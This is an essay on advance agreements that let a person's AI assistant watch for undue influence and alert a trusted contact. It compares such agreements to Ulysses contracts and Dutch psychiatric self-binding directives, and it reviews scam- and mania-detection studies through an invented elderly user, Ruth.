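# Agreeing in Advance to Be Watched for Undue Influence: Trusted Contacts, Ulysses Contracts and AI Assistants

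## Why someone would agree in advance to be watched

An advance agreement to influence monitoring is an arrangement between a person and an AI assistant about what should happen if someone later manipulates that person. The assistant acts for and takes instructions from this person, who is called its principal. Influence monitoring means watching the principal's messages, dealings or relationships for signs of undue influence, which is pressure or manipulation that replaces a person's own judgment with the influencer's. The agreement covers what the assistant may watch for, whom it may alert, and how hard it will be for the principal to cancel. The most similar arrangements are the psychiatric self-binding directive, in which people ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse during a crisis; the trusted contacts whom customers of US brokerages can name; and Trusted Contact, a feature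 added to ChatGPT in May 2026.

Someone might agree in advance to be watched because an assistant that does what its principal asks will keep doing so even when a swindler, a cult or a controlling partner is manipulating the principal. It will send the money, filter out a sister's messages and draft a new will. A principal who is only half persuaded may still accept help at that stage. But once manipulation has changed the principal's values or loyalties so completely that they sincerely endorse the result, they will refuse any check on outside influence and will probably take the offer as an insult to their friends. The principal therefore has to agree to the check beforehand, while they still want it.

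Ruth, an invented example used throughout, is 70 and lives alone. Her AI assistant handles her mail and payments. Over the past few months she has found a new circle of friends online, and she enjoys their company. She has no particular reason to suspect them, but she realizes that this would also be true if they were frauds. Within a year, she might be seeing less of her old acquaintances and sending the new friends expensive presents. She might do this because the friends are sincere and she likes them, or because they are manipulating her. The assistant would handle much the same mail and payments either way.

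Researchers have already imagined assistants that act on signs of this sort. The workshop report *CCC / Code 8.7 Applying AI in the Fight Against Modern Slavery* (Bliss, Briers and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional trafficking survivor, Susan, who asks her assistant to find short-term housing. Her lease has eight months left, so the assistant asks what is wrong and learns of an eviction. It treats the eviction as a possible tipping point toward exploitation, and steers her to safer housing and away from people who might draw her back. Meanwhile, it gathers information useful to social workers and the police. Susan never chooses what the assistant may look for or who may learn from it, but an advance agreement would let her do so.

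The worry also appears in a more general form in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one and gain a similar amount of influence. The assumption can fail if people are manipulated, because someone with a perfectly loyal AI can still lose if an attacker manipulates the person instead of the AI. Wei Dai argued in a comment that an AI which respects its user's mistakes will serve that user much worse than one which understands the user's real goals, especially when unaligned AIs are around to exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that the AI should serve what the user would prefer on reflection. That helps Ruth only if her assistant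 can tell which of her changes of mind reflection would have produced anyway, and Christiano granted that reflection might end in values opposed to the person's present ones. With an advance agreement, the assistant has less to work out, because Ruth says beforehand which changes worry her.

### What made the mast work

Lawyers and philosophers use the term Ulysses contract for an agreement in which a person asks others to act against that person's later wishes in stated circumstances. The name comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (here in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation). The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will soon pass the Sirens, whose singing lures men to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, he should have the men tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs to be released. Ulysses explains this to the crew.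 When he hears the song he signals for release, and two of the men add more rope. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

As the Dickinson College Commentaries point out, the Sirens promise Ulysses knowledge. They tell him that whoever listens to their song goes home wiser, which gives him what seems like a good reason to stop.

Ulysses's plan works partly because he knows in advance what the danger is, when it will come and when it will end. The Sirens are the first thing on his route, and their voices carry only so far. The plan also works because his crew, their ears blocked with wax, can hear neither the song nor any argument he might make for stopping. They can only see him gesture, and they already have orders for how to respond, so nobody on board has to judge whether he is in his right mind.

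In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students in international relations a question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? On Homer's ship the answer is fairly easy, because everybody knows when the Sirens began to sing, and the shipmates trust the Ulysses who spoke before then.

Ruth has almost none of this. She knows that manipulation happens to people, but not that it is happening to her. If it does happen, nobody will be able to identify the week in which friendliness turned into pressure, so nobody can say for certain whether she gave a particular instruction before or after that. The manipulation may also never end, and an arrangement that holds until the danger has passed could then last for the rest of her life. Unlike Ulysses's crew, the people and the assistant around her are exposed to the same influence. A relative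 who calls the new friends may find them charming, and the assistant processes every message they send. The worst problem is that a request for release is ambiguous in her case. Ulysses's plea meant that the song had reached him, but if Ruth asks to cancel the monitoring, she may be under someone's influence or she may be tired of being watched.

A later episode in the same book is closer to her situation. In Samuel Butler's translation (1900), the crew insist on landing at the island of the sun-god, whose cattle they must not harm, and Ulysses makes every man swear to leave the herds alone. Contrary winds then hold the ship there for a month. The men keep their word while the grain and wine last, but when they are hungry and Ulysses is away asleep, Eurylochus tells them that no death is as bad as famine. They slaughter the best of the cows, Zeus wrecks the ship, and everyone but Ulysses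 drowns. Eurylochus had tightened Ulysses' ropes earlier without difficulty, but he could not hear the song himself. This time he and the rest of the crew were all hungry, and they had only an oath, with nobody outside the group to hold them to it.

### Schelling and Elster on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling used the Sirens to introduce examples from ordinary life. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he recalled seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition as a boy and resolving to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made this decision each evening while he was warm. When he woke up cold in the night, he cursed his earlier self and swore to restore the blanket, but the next evening he was warm and left it off again. Schelling suggested that people often behave as if they had two selves competing for control, and that they manage the absent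 self much as they would manage somebody else. For example, they put the alarm clock across the room or give a trustworthy friend authority over their cigarettes.

Two years later, in the lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling distinguished ordinary changes in taste from those a person disowns in advance. A traveler who expects to want the late movie may make sure the hotel room has a television. Schelling was concerned with the traveler who expects to want the movie and for that reason asks for a room without one. Ruth disowns in advance only changes that someone has engineered. She does not mind the thought of new hobbies, politics or friends that come about in other ways.

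Schelling then asked whether helpers may keep a promise to restrain someone who later releases them from it. He observed that with a drunk friend we usually feel bound to the sober self who made the request, because we will have to explain ourselves to that self tomorrow. A captured principal may never return to their earlier self, so this reason may not apply. Schelling also considered Captain Ahab, whose shipmates hold him down, over his pleas, while the blacksmith sears the stump of his leg. He first thought this an easy case, since Ahab would thank them, but then decided that thanks do not show the act was right. That doubt is stronger in Ruth's case, because she might one day thank the friends who changed her as warmly as she would thank the niece who stopped them.

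As Schelling described it, American law does little to help people bind themselves. A guest at a weight-loss resort cannot legally authorize the management to keep him there once he asks to leave. A promise needs a second party, who can always release the first, so a promise to oneself binds nobody. Schelling considered ways to fill this gap, including letting someone authorize a list of people to denounce him for breaking a vow, which is similar to naming a trusted contact. He also saw the danger that the wrong self might act first and use the law to protect its own position. If Ruth's friends are frauds and she signs up a month too late, the person she names to watch over her could be one of them.

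The standard treatment of the subject is *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster. On his account, people bind themselves when they make a decision now in order to make a later decision more likely, by setting something in motion in the outside world. Firm resolve does not count. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that a friend who holds a drinker's car keys is not such a mechanism, because the friend has to decide at midnight whether to honor the earlier request. The objection applies to any arrangement that relies on a human contact, including Ruth's, because her niece might reconsider.

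Elster returned to the topic in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Its opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, lists three things people protect themselves against: passion, change of preference, and time-inconsistency (roughly, plans that fail when the time comes to carry them out). Ruth has most cause to fear a change of preference, because it may not pass the way a passion generally does. In his lecture, Schelling reports a test Elster had proposed for deciding which self deserves to win. Typically, one self plans ahead and constrains the other, which is absorbed in the moment. The test suits drinkers and smokers, but it fits Ruth less well, because she could still plan perfectly well if captured and would have her friends to help her.

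By 2000 Elster had also moved away from his earlier view that constitutions are a way for societies to bind themselves. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his new book, Elster (2000) credited the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and added that Ulysses had stopped the rowers' ears as well as having himself tied up. His change of mind concerned constitutions, not individuals like Ruth, but it is still a reason to ask who wants the monitoring. If the idea came from relatives who want her estate, calling it "self-binding" makes it sound more voluntary than it is.

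### Five parts and three powers

Any arrangement of this kind has five working parts. On the ship each was simple; for Ruth each is a decision.

| Part | On Ulysses's ship | What Ruth must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Document: the record of what the principal asked for | Spoken orders to the crew, shortly before the island | What to write down, and how to show that she meant it |
| Trigger: the sign, or combination of signs, that sets off the response | His signal for release | Which payments, messages or silences should count |
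| Contact: the person who hears of the concern | The crew, already on the spot | Whom she trusts, and will still trust |
| Response: what follows the trigger | More rope | Whether anyone may do more than talk to her |
| Cancellation rule: the terms for ending or changing the arrangement | No release within earshot of the song | Whether she can stop it at once, after a wait, or not at all |

The response can carry any of three powers, the weakest of which is to tell someone. A trusted contact, as the term is used here, hears of a concern but has no authority to decide anything. Telling can still change what happens. Elster gave the example of a smoker who announces to friends that he is quitting and can then no longer smoke without hearing sarcastic comments. Ruth, similarly, could no longer empty her savings unnoticed. Telling can also go against her later wishes, since the assistant will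 speak even if she has since asked it to keep quiet.

A stronger power is to place a hold, which stops a transaction or decision for a limited time. Schelling called mandatory delay the law's chief device against rash acts, but noted that it works only against a self that takes control for less time than the delay lasts. Manipulators who have spent a year on Ruth can wait another week, so a hold is useful against them mainly because it gives someone like her niece time to step in, for example by visiting her.

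The strongest power is to override, which means refusing Ruth's instruction however long she persists. Ulysses's crew did this to him. It is the hardest power to justify because Ruth may well keep her decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Courts ordinarily respect a refusal from someone who has it. Ruth might reasonably grant the first two powers and withhold the third. The assistant would then send the money if she still wanted to send it after her niece had called and the hold had run out.

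## What the document says: psychiatric self-binding directives

Ruth might not give anyone the power to override her, but some people with severe mental illness want to, and they do so in a self-binding directive. This is an unusual form of psychiatric advance directive, a document stating which treatment someone wants or refuses in a future mental health crisis. People often write ordinary advance directives in the hope of avoiding compulsory treatment, whereas someone who writes a self-binding directive wants it to start sooner, even if they refuse it at the time.

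Bipolar disorder is the clearest case. People with a severe form have episodes of mania, and usually of depression, with long periods of good health in between. During mania, they are typically elated, tireless and free of doubt, and may spend money, take drugs or make new friends on a scale they later regret.

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. He says that when he is manic he lets in all sorts of people, who rob him. His family can tell when an episode is starting and often warn his clinicians. But P resists treatment then and seems to have things under control, so he usually doesn't meet the threshold for compulsory treatment in English law.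 By the time he does, his belongings and relationships have already suffered. When he is well, P asks for compulsory admission at the first signs of an episode, although he hates being detained. He had been repeating this request for three years, but English law gave his clinicians no established way to act on it.

P is only one patient, and Gergel and Owen chose his case to support their argument for such directives. But if the law permits force only once the danger is serious, anyone whose illness damages their finances and friendships before it makes them dangerous will have the same problem.

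### From the first draft to the review

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with a statute written for self-binding directives. The current rules are in its Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care, which has been in force since 2020 and is published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) is the best source on how the rules work in practice. It is based on interviews with seven people with a directive, thirteen professionals who had dealt with directives, and one policy expert.

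A person making a self-binding directive must be at least 16 and able to reasonably assess their own interests in the matter. They write it with their care manager, the clinician responsible for their care, who must tell them that a relative, a friend or an official patients' adviser can help. The directive must state the circumstances in which the person needs compulsory care to prevent serious harm and those in which that care ends, the care that clinicians may give and its maximum duration, how long the directive remains valid, and which relatives or friends the clinicians should contact. A care plan accompanies the directive. An independent doctor, or another approved expert, certifies that the person is capable of making the decision. The person, the care manager and the institution's medical director then sign and date the directive, and the medical director sends certified copies to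 the care provider and the public prosecutor, among others.

The policy expert in van Melle and colleagues' study described the drafting as a negotiation in which the psychiatrist points out requests that clinicians could not carry out. This can prevent much bitterness later. One man wrote in his directive that he wanted biperiden, a drug for the side effects of antipsychotics, instead of antipsychotics. His clinicians did not give it to him, most likely because it would have been poor practice. He believed they were saving money, and said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists.

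The most personal part of a directive is the list of warning signs. P's list includes fast speech, irritability and grandiosity, which any psychiatrist might have suggested, but also "bible-bashing," going traveling and talking about philosophical questions. Plenty of healthy people do all three, but they count as signs for P because he has seen many times what tends to follow them. A sign can still be hard to apply. One Dutch author's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement," and the author admitted that it was difficult to say where normal excitement ended and mania began.

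Usually the care manager is the first to notice that the circumstances described in the directive have arisen, but relatives may be better at it. One woman told van Melle and colleagues that her sister had called the clinic to say that things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the woman the day before and that nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister, who had seen an earlier episode, was right.

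A relative's report alone cannot start compulsory treatment. The medical director arranges for an examination by an independent psychiatrist, who must not have treated the author within the past year. This psychiatrist reports on the author's symptoms, the harm they may cause and the care needed to prevent it. The public prosecutor then applies to a judge, who hears the author (unless they are unable or unwilling to be heard) and must rule within three working days, rather than the three weeks allowed without a directive. A government memorandum on a draft reform, internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*, adds that the psychiatrist should verify that the author's present situation matches the one described in the directive. If it does not, the clinicians have to use the ordinary procedure.

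If the judge agrees, the clinicians may give the care the directive describes, for no longer than the author allowed. This care might include medication or admission to a hospital, but the statute's list of compulsory care also includes limits on visitors and the use of communication devices. According to the memorandum, neither the medical director nor the prosecutor may depart from what the author wrote. A psychiatrist who thinks the author needs something more must say so, and the case may then have to go through the ordinary procedure.

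The steps can take too long. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to begin at once, but the authorization still did not arrive within three days. In another case, a patient had asked in the directive for medication immediately on admission, but the outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that the directive existed. Ruhr University Bochum (2023), reporting on research by some of its staff in three countries, recommends storing directives digitally so that clinicians can find them in a crisis.

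Van Melle and colleagues advise that the author, the clinicians and a trusted person review the episode together afterwards and update the directive. The woman with the observant sister had done this. She said she learned more every time she fell ill, and could add which medications she did and did not like. Others worried that clinicians seldom held these reviews, so a directive might no longer match its author's wishes.

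### The law in the Netherlands, the United States, and England and Wales

The first Dutch statute on self-binding, published in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2006), took effect in 2008. It allowed a judge to authorize admission once the circumstances in the directive had arisen, even if the disorder was not causing any danger. That would have suited P. The 2020 law now requires the judge to find that the ordinary criteria for compulsory care are also met, which means that the person's disorder is leading to serious harm, voluntary care is not possible, no less burdensome option would be enough, and the care is proportionate and likely to work.

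One psychiatrist in van Melle and colleagues' study nevertheless described a directive as a way to treat a patient before he met the serious-harm criterion. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the law. The difference may be smaller in practice, because judges can act on a risk of harm and a good directive explains what the early signs lead to. But under the law as written, a directive now mainly gives the person who writes it a faster ruling and a plan prepared in advance.

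In May 2025, Dutch ministers asked the Hoge Raad, the country's supreme court, for advice on a draft bill that would create a shortened procedure for directives and allow temporary compulsory care while the judge's ruling is pending. Few people have used directives so far. Nauta and Meynen, in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025), note that critics have called the 2020 law as a whole a "bureaucratic monster." They also report that coercion has not yet fallen, although reducing it was one of the law's main aims. Their finding concerns all compulsory care, of which directives are a tiny part.

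In the United States, the law on self-binding directives varies by state. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) finds elements of self-binding in several states, such as letting someone consent to mental health treatment in advance in a document they cannot revoke while they lack capacity. It cites statutes from Washington, Minnesota and Oregon. Gergel and Owen (2015) used a stricter definition and knew of only one state, Washington, that offered a real self-binding directive. Since 2003, Washington has let people consent to treatment in a directive and waive their right to refuse it. States also differ on formalities. In Louisiana, a clinician must certify the capacity of anyone who writes a directive about mental health treatment, but not of someone who writes one about physical treatment.

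England and Wales have chosen a milder approach. Section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* introduces the advance choice document, a written statement that a person makes while they have capacity, setting out their "decisions, wishes or feelings" about being admitted, detained or treated if they later lack it. Health bodies will have to provide information about these documents and help suitable people to write them, for example by arranging a conversation with someone qualified. They must also bear in mind that a document is particularly useful in the year after someone leaves a psychiatric hospital. P could use an advance choice document to ask for early admission, but section 44 creates no new power to admit him earlier.

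The section is also not yet in force. Parliament passed the act in December 2025, and a few provisions on other subjects took effect in February 2026. As of July 2026, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gave no timetable for the remaining changes. In *The Mental Health Act 2025*, the charity Rethink Mental Illness expects the main changes to take effect over ten years, starting in 2027 at the earliest.

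### Do patients want this, and does it help?

In the largest survey on the question, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question was whether it is a good idea to have a "self-binding statement", under which others should respect a person's care plan even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of these respondents, 719 (77%) thought that it was, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) disagreed.

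In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analyzed the explanations that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Among them, 463 (82%) were in favor, and 411 of those 463 said in some form that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Many described a distinct shift into a state in which they could no longer decide well. Sixty-five people rejected the idea, and 26 of them said that their thinking remained valid when they were unwell. One reported being happy and productive when manic, and expected psychiatrists to press for unwanted treatment.

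The survey shows that many people with bipolar disorder are open to binding themselves, but 77% is probably too high an estimate of how many would sign. Only 5.6% of the mailing list responded, counting carers. The question began by saying that "some people think" the idea is good, and it did not mention force. People also approve of such documents much more often than they write them. For ordinary advance documents, the review *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* reports from the same survey that about 17% of respondents had made a statement requesting treatment and about 6% had made a formal refusal.

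One undecided respondent raised a worry that applies directly to Ruth: "How do you know someone else has not befriended that person for financial gain?" Only four of the 565 respondents mentioned undue influence from relatives, clinicians or anyone else. The concern is more common in academic writing. Stephenson and colleagues reviewed 50 articles on self-binding directives and found that 13 warned of undue influence on patients to accept treatment or admission, and 10 warned of undue influence while a directive is being drafted.

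The most frequent argument in those 50 articles, appearing in 38, was that directives promote the autonomy of the person who writes them, and the most frequent objection, appearing in 26, was that they diminish it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the two sides often mean different things by "autonomy". A directive can serve someone's long-term plans while stopping them from doing what they want that day. The counts measure how often academics raise an argument, not how good it is. Only seven of the articles offered any empirical evidence.

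People who have lived with a directive seem to worry less about such questions. Van Melle and colleagues' interviewees hardly mentioned the ethical objections and complained instead about slow courts and missing paperwork. The researchers take this as a hint that the objections do not apply in practice. This evidence is weak because they found the patients through professionals who had worked with directives, and all seven patients had chosen to have one. Someone who had regretted a directive and given it up would not have been eligible. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in Germany, where directives have no legal basis, that also included relatives and researchers in ethics and law. According to van Melle and colleagues' summary, those interviewees did list undue influence during drafting among the risks.

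Randomized trials would be stronger evidence, but the ones that Stephenson and colleagues cite tested documents that were not self-binding. The English CRIMSON trial (2013) tested joint crisis plans, which patients with psychosis agree with their clinicians. In the French trial by Tinland and colleagues (2022), peer workers, who have experience of mental illness, helped patients write advance directives. Both trials examined whether the documents reduced compulsory treatment or admission. Stephenson and colleagues point out that this is the wrong measure for a self-binding directive, because the person who writes one is asking to be admitted. If P's directive worked, it would lead to a compulsory admission, which would count as a failure in such a trial. A fairer test would compare how much money and property patients lost, how long they stayed in the hospital and whether they were glad of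 the directive afterwards. In 2023 Stephenson and colleagues were still calling for pilot projects.

The trials of ordinary documents offer one practical lesson for anyone drafting a document of this kind. Stephenson and colleagues cite the French trial, among other studies, to conclude that people need a third party's help to complete such a document at all.

### Ruth's document, clause by clause

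Ruth can take most of her headings from the Dutch statute. She could begin by describing herself.

> *1. I make friends easily and I like giving presents. I do not want to be protected from new friends, new opinions or silly purchases. I want help if someone is deceiving me, cutting me off from other people or pressing me for money.*

Stephenson and colleagues recommend including a short biographical section in psychiatric directives to help readers interpret the rest. Ruth needs one even more, because without it a niece who has always thought her extravagant could mistake an expensive present for a warning sign.

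> *2. These things would be unlike me: sending more than $500 to someone I have never met in person; asking my assistant to hide a payment from my niece; missing our Sunday call three weeks in a row; letting a new friend help with my will. Any two of them within a month count as a warning.*

The method is the same as P's. The signs are specific, they describe a departure from what is normal for this person, and someone else can observe them. But P drew up his list after about twenty admissions, and the people in the British survey were mostly describing something that had happened to them. Ruth has never been captured, as far as she knows, so she has to guess what it would look like. In the Netherlands, peer experts sometimes help patients draft directives, and somebody who has lost savings to a false friend could do the same for Ruth. That person would know, for instance, when they had started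 lying to their family, though Ruth is a different person and would face a different fraud.

> *3. My assistant may look for these signs in the mail, payments and calls that it handles for me. My niece and my neighbor Walter may also tell it if they notice one.*

This clause could be used, with little change, in an agreement to be watched for undue influence. The Dutch woman's sister noticed what the clinic had missed, and Walter might see a stranger's car outside Ruth's house when nothing unusual has appeared in her accounts.

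> *4. My assistant does not have to prove that anyone is manipulating me before it tells my niece. Neither of them may treat a warning as proof.*

The main difference between Ruth's document and a psychiatric directive is that nobody can confirm that the change she fears has happened. Before Dutch clinicians can act on a psychiatric directive, an independent psychiatrist has to examine the author and a judge has to agree. Both can ask whether a known illness has returned. Ruth has no illness to diagnose, and she might well pass a doctor's test of her decision-making capacity. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Without a similar way to check whether she has changed, Ruth has good reason to keep the response mild.

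> *5. After a warning, my assistant will tell me what it has noticed and then tell my niece. It may also hold any payment of more than $2,000 to a new friend for three days. After that it will do as I ask. It may not show my niece my messages, block my friends' calls or tell my brother anything.*

The first half of this clause contains requests and the second half contains refusals. Stephenson and colleagues advise that a template for psychiatric directives should have room for both. Ruth's refusals matter because a worried relative may think first of separating her from her friends. Dutch clinicians can similarly obtain authority to limit a patient's visitors. The three days are only a placeholder, but Ruth should write down some maximum length, as people who write Dutch directives must. Her assistant has an advantage over a Dutch court because it can apply the hold before the money leaves.

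> *6. This document lasts for one year. After each warning, and before I renew it, I will go through it with my niece and my lawyer. We will remove any sign that has caused a false alarm.*

A review helps Ruth, as it does patients, because a first draft is likely to be wrong somewhere. But a psychiatric review usually takes place after the patient has recovered. Gergel and Owen note that people with mania often regain capacity in about a month and can then say whether the treatment came too early or too late. If Ruth is captured, she may still be captured at the review, insist that the warning was a false alarm and ask to remove the sign that triggered it. The lawyer attends for this reason, and Ruth should not be able to remove a sign on her own the day after it triggers a warning. In the Netherlands, people can change or withdraw a directive while it is in effect, but they must go through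 the same steps as when they first signed it. Ruth's own terms for canceling need a separate clause and more thought.

> *7. My lawyer has spoken to me alone, gains nothing from my will, and is satisfied that I understand this document and that it was my idea. My lawyer, my niece and I have signed and dated it, and each of us has a copy. My assistant has one too.*

The lawyer does two jobs taken from the Dutch procedure: certifying that the author can make the decision, which was the independent doctor's job, and watching the niece. A psychologist in van Melle and colleagues' study described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner had none, and thought that the partner and the professionals should each keep an eye on the other's influence over the directive. The copies are there because a directive is useless if nobody can find it, a problem met by the patient whose ward heard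 about her directive a week late.

Before Ruth signs, the lawyer should also tell her what could go wrong. Stephenson and colleagues ask for the same with psychiatric directives, since people who make them need to know that others may override what they say in a crisis. Ruth's risks are smaller because she still makes the final decision about her payments. A hold could delay money that a real friend urgently needs, and her niece could learn about a friendship that Ruth would rather keep private.

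## What the AI watches for, and how often it would be wrong

Ruth's document lets her assistant look for warning signs in the mail, payments and calls it handles for her. She could also give it access to her calendar, which would show a run of canceled lunches with old friends, or let it check her conversations with it. She might ask it how to sell bonds quickly, or whether it is normal for a friend to want a loan kept quiet. These conversations would probably reveal the most, but she may stop asking such questions if she knows that one could lead to a call to her niece. Payments are less intimate and less informative, since they show that money left her account but not what someone told her beforehand. Her messages may show what she was told, but checking them would also expose what other people wrote to her in private.

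She also has to decide how far back the assistant may look. This matters a great deal for slow frauds, because a fraudster may say in the first week that he is an engineer and contradict himself four months later, and neither message looks suspicious alone. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector for scams that unfold over a whole conversation. It was tested on 83 romance scams, half of which ran to 469 messages or more. A version that read only the last six messages recognized 48.2% of the scams, one that read each transcript in full recognized 97.6%, and one that kept a running summary recognized all of them.

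To keep less data, the assistant could delete the messages and store only the running summary, a few lines such as "says he works on an oil rig; has postponed two meetings; asked her not to mention him to her niece." It could store even less, such as the number of messages and total payments each week. A thief would learn less about Ruth from these records than from a full archive, but the assistant would also miss more scams. On a second set of conversations, a stripped-down detector that judged from the summary alone missed 8 of 128 scams, while the full system missed 2. The summary had left out details such as a shifting identity. Deleting the messages would also make an alert hard to dispute, because Ruth could not look up what a friend had written. She might let the assistant keep messages for two months and only summaries after that.

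### One permission or many prompts

Ruth could grant all this once, when she signs, or the assistant could ask her each time before it looks at something. People soon stop reading such prompts, although asking each time sounds more respectful. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 people who use AI agents. Only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

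The participants then did tasks with two kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompts let them allow an action once, deny it, or always allow a whole tool, such as email. The researchers' system, ConLeash, also offered lasting permissions with limits, such as searching only one folder, and asked again when the agent went beyond those limits. Participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. They also wrote 48 rules in plain language before starting work, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned 45 of these into rules that software could check and enforce. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos," were too vague to convert.

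The study was small, recruited people through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and concerned files and emails, not friendships. It does suggest that people can state limits in advance if the limits are specific. But Ruth's limits would be harder to enforce. ConLeash's rules cannot express time, so they cannot include conditions such as "three weeks in a row" or "within a month." They also could not tell an outside guest from a colleague on a calendar invitation, and "a new friend" is a vaguer category than either. A language model would have to interpret those parts of Ruth's document, and she could not be sure in advance how it would do so.

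Another reason to settle permission for influence monitoring beforehand is that an assistant that asks each time gives Ruth a chance to cancel each time, even after her friends have turned her against the arrangement. A single permission can become outdated, but Ruth's document deals with this by expiring after a year.

### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a named event, such as a transfer of more than $500 to someone Ruth has never met, or a change to her will. Ruth can predict when it will go off, and anyone can check afterwards whether it should have. But the event may be innocent, as when she pays a deposit to a roofer she found online. A fraudster who learns the limit can also avoid the trigger by asking for $450 several times. And the trigger may go off late, because the manipulation may have been going on for a year by the time she changes her will.

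A baseline trigger compares Ruth with her own past. She normally talks to her niece every Sunday, so three missed calls in a row are unusual for her, though they wouldn't be for someone who phones twice a year. The assistant needs to observe a long period of ordinary life to learn what is normal for her. If it then keeps updating that baseline, a slow enough change will never stand out, but if it stops updating, Ruth will eventually set off alerts just by getting older.

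Finally, a model could read Ruth's messages and judge that a relationship looks manipulative. This could catch flattery, threats and isolation before they affect her money or her Sunday routine. But she would find this trigger the hardest to predict or contest. Her document leaves it out, since all four of her signs are events or departures from habit. Whether she should add it depends on how accurate such judgments are.

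### Scams and controlling relationships

The best results are for scams. Adnan and colleagues tested their detector on 128 scam conversations and 150 innocent ones. It caught 126 of the scams (98.4%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the innocent conversations (2.7%). In a separate test with 12 conversations, 100 people working without help identified 73.5% of the scams but recognized only 49.5% of the innocent conversations as innocent, often because they were unsure.

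Most of the innocent conversations in the detector's test were ordinary chat, so the researchers also wrote 76 harmless ones that begin the way scams do, for example with a wrong number or a relative who needs money. The detector flagged 5 of these (6.6%), including 2 of the 10 that started with a wrong number. It also caught all 83 romance scams, but that collection contains no innocent romances, so a detector that flagged every affectionate stranger would have scored just as well.

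Other systems have had more trouble with romance scams. *Scam Shield* (2025) reports that a group of models voting together caught more than 97% of finance, pet and loan scams but only 73% of romance scams, which rely more on emotion than on talk of money. General-purpose safety filters do far worse. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 18.8% of romance-scam dialogues, each time in reaction to a harmless message. LlamaGuard 3, another filter, flagged none. The OpenAI tool looks mainly for abusive language, whereas romance scammers use charm, so Ruth's assistant would need a detector built to catch these scams.

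Some people manipulate others for reasons other than money. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) examined coercive control, in which one partner wears down the other's freedom through surveillance, isolation and rules. The researchers wrote to seven AI models as a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She has decided she was wrong to object and asks for help with an apology letter. The researchers varied his stated reason for tracking her, translated the request into nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

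GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in every language to write the letter, and they almost always described the tracking as control. The other five models described it as control in 40% to 86% of replies, depending on the language and the boyfriend's reason. In Hindi, they called it control 83% of the time when he said he wanted to keep her safe, but only 40% of the time when the woman explained that an ex had cheated on him. This is worrying for Ruth because she may repeat a manipulator's explanations to her assistant in good faith.

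The strong results also call for caution because every version of the story described a controlling boyfriend. A model that saw control in every couple would have scored perfectly. The study therefore cannot show how often GPT-5.5 or Claude would flag two people who share their locations to make meeting for dinner easier.

### Early signs of mania

Psychiatrists have spent years developing triggers based on changes from a bipolar patient's baseline, hoping to notice an episode before the patient does. They can check their results against a clinician's diagnosis, which anyone watching for manipulation cannot do.

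In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026) gave 178 patients a ring that records sleep and movement, and followed them for an average of 540 days. They analyzed the 43 who reported at least one period of hypomanic symptoms, which resemble those of mania but may be milder. A model using only the ring's data and patients' age, sex and medication at the start of the study detected 92% of the symptomatic periods and wrongly flagged 12% of the healthy ones. About 66% of its alerts were correct.

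That is a good result, but the model was recognizing symptoms already under way rather than forecasting them. The researchers identified the symptomatic periods from patients' weekly questionnaires, although the ring is used because patients underreport these symptoms. Symptoms were present in 20.4% of the periods analyzed. If they had been present in 2%, only about 14% of the same detector's alerts would have been correct.

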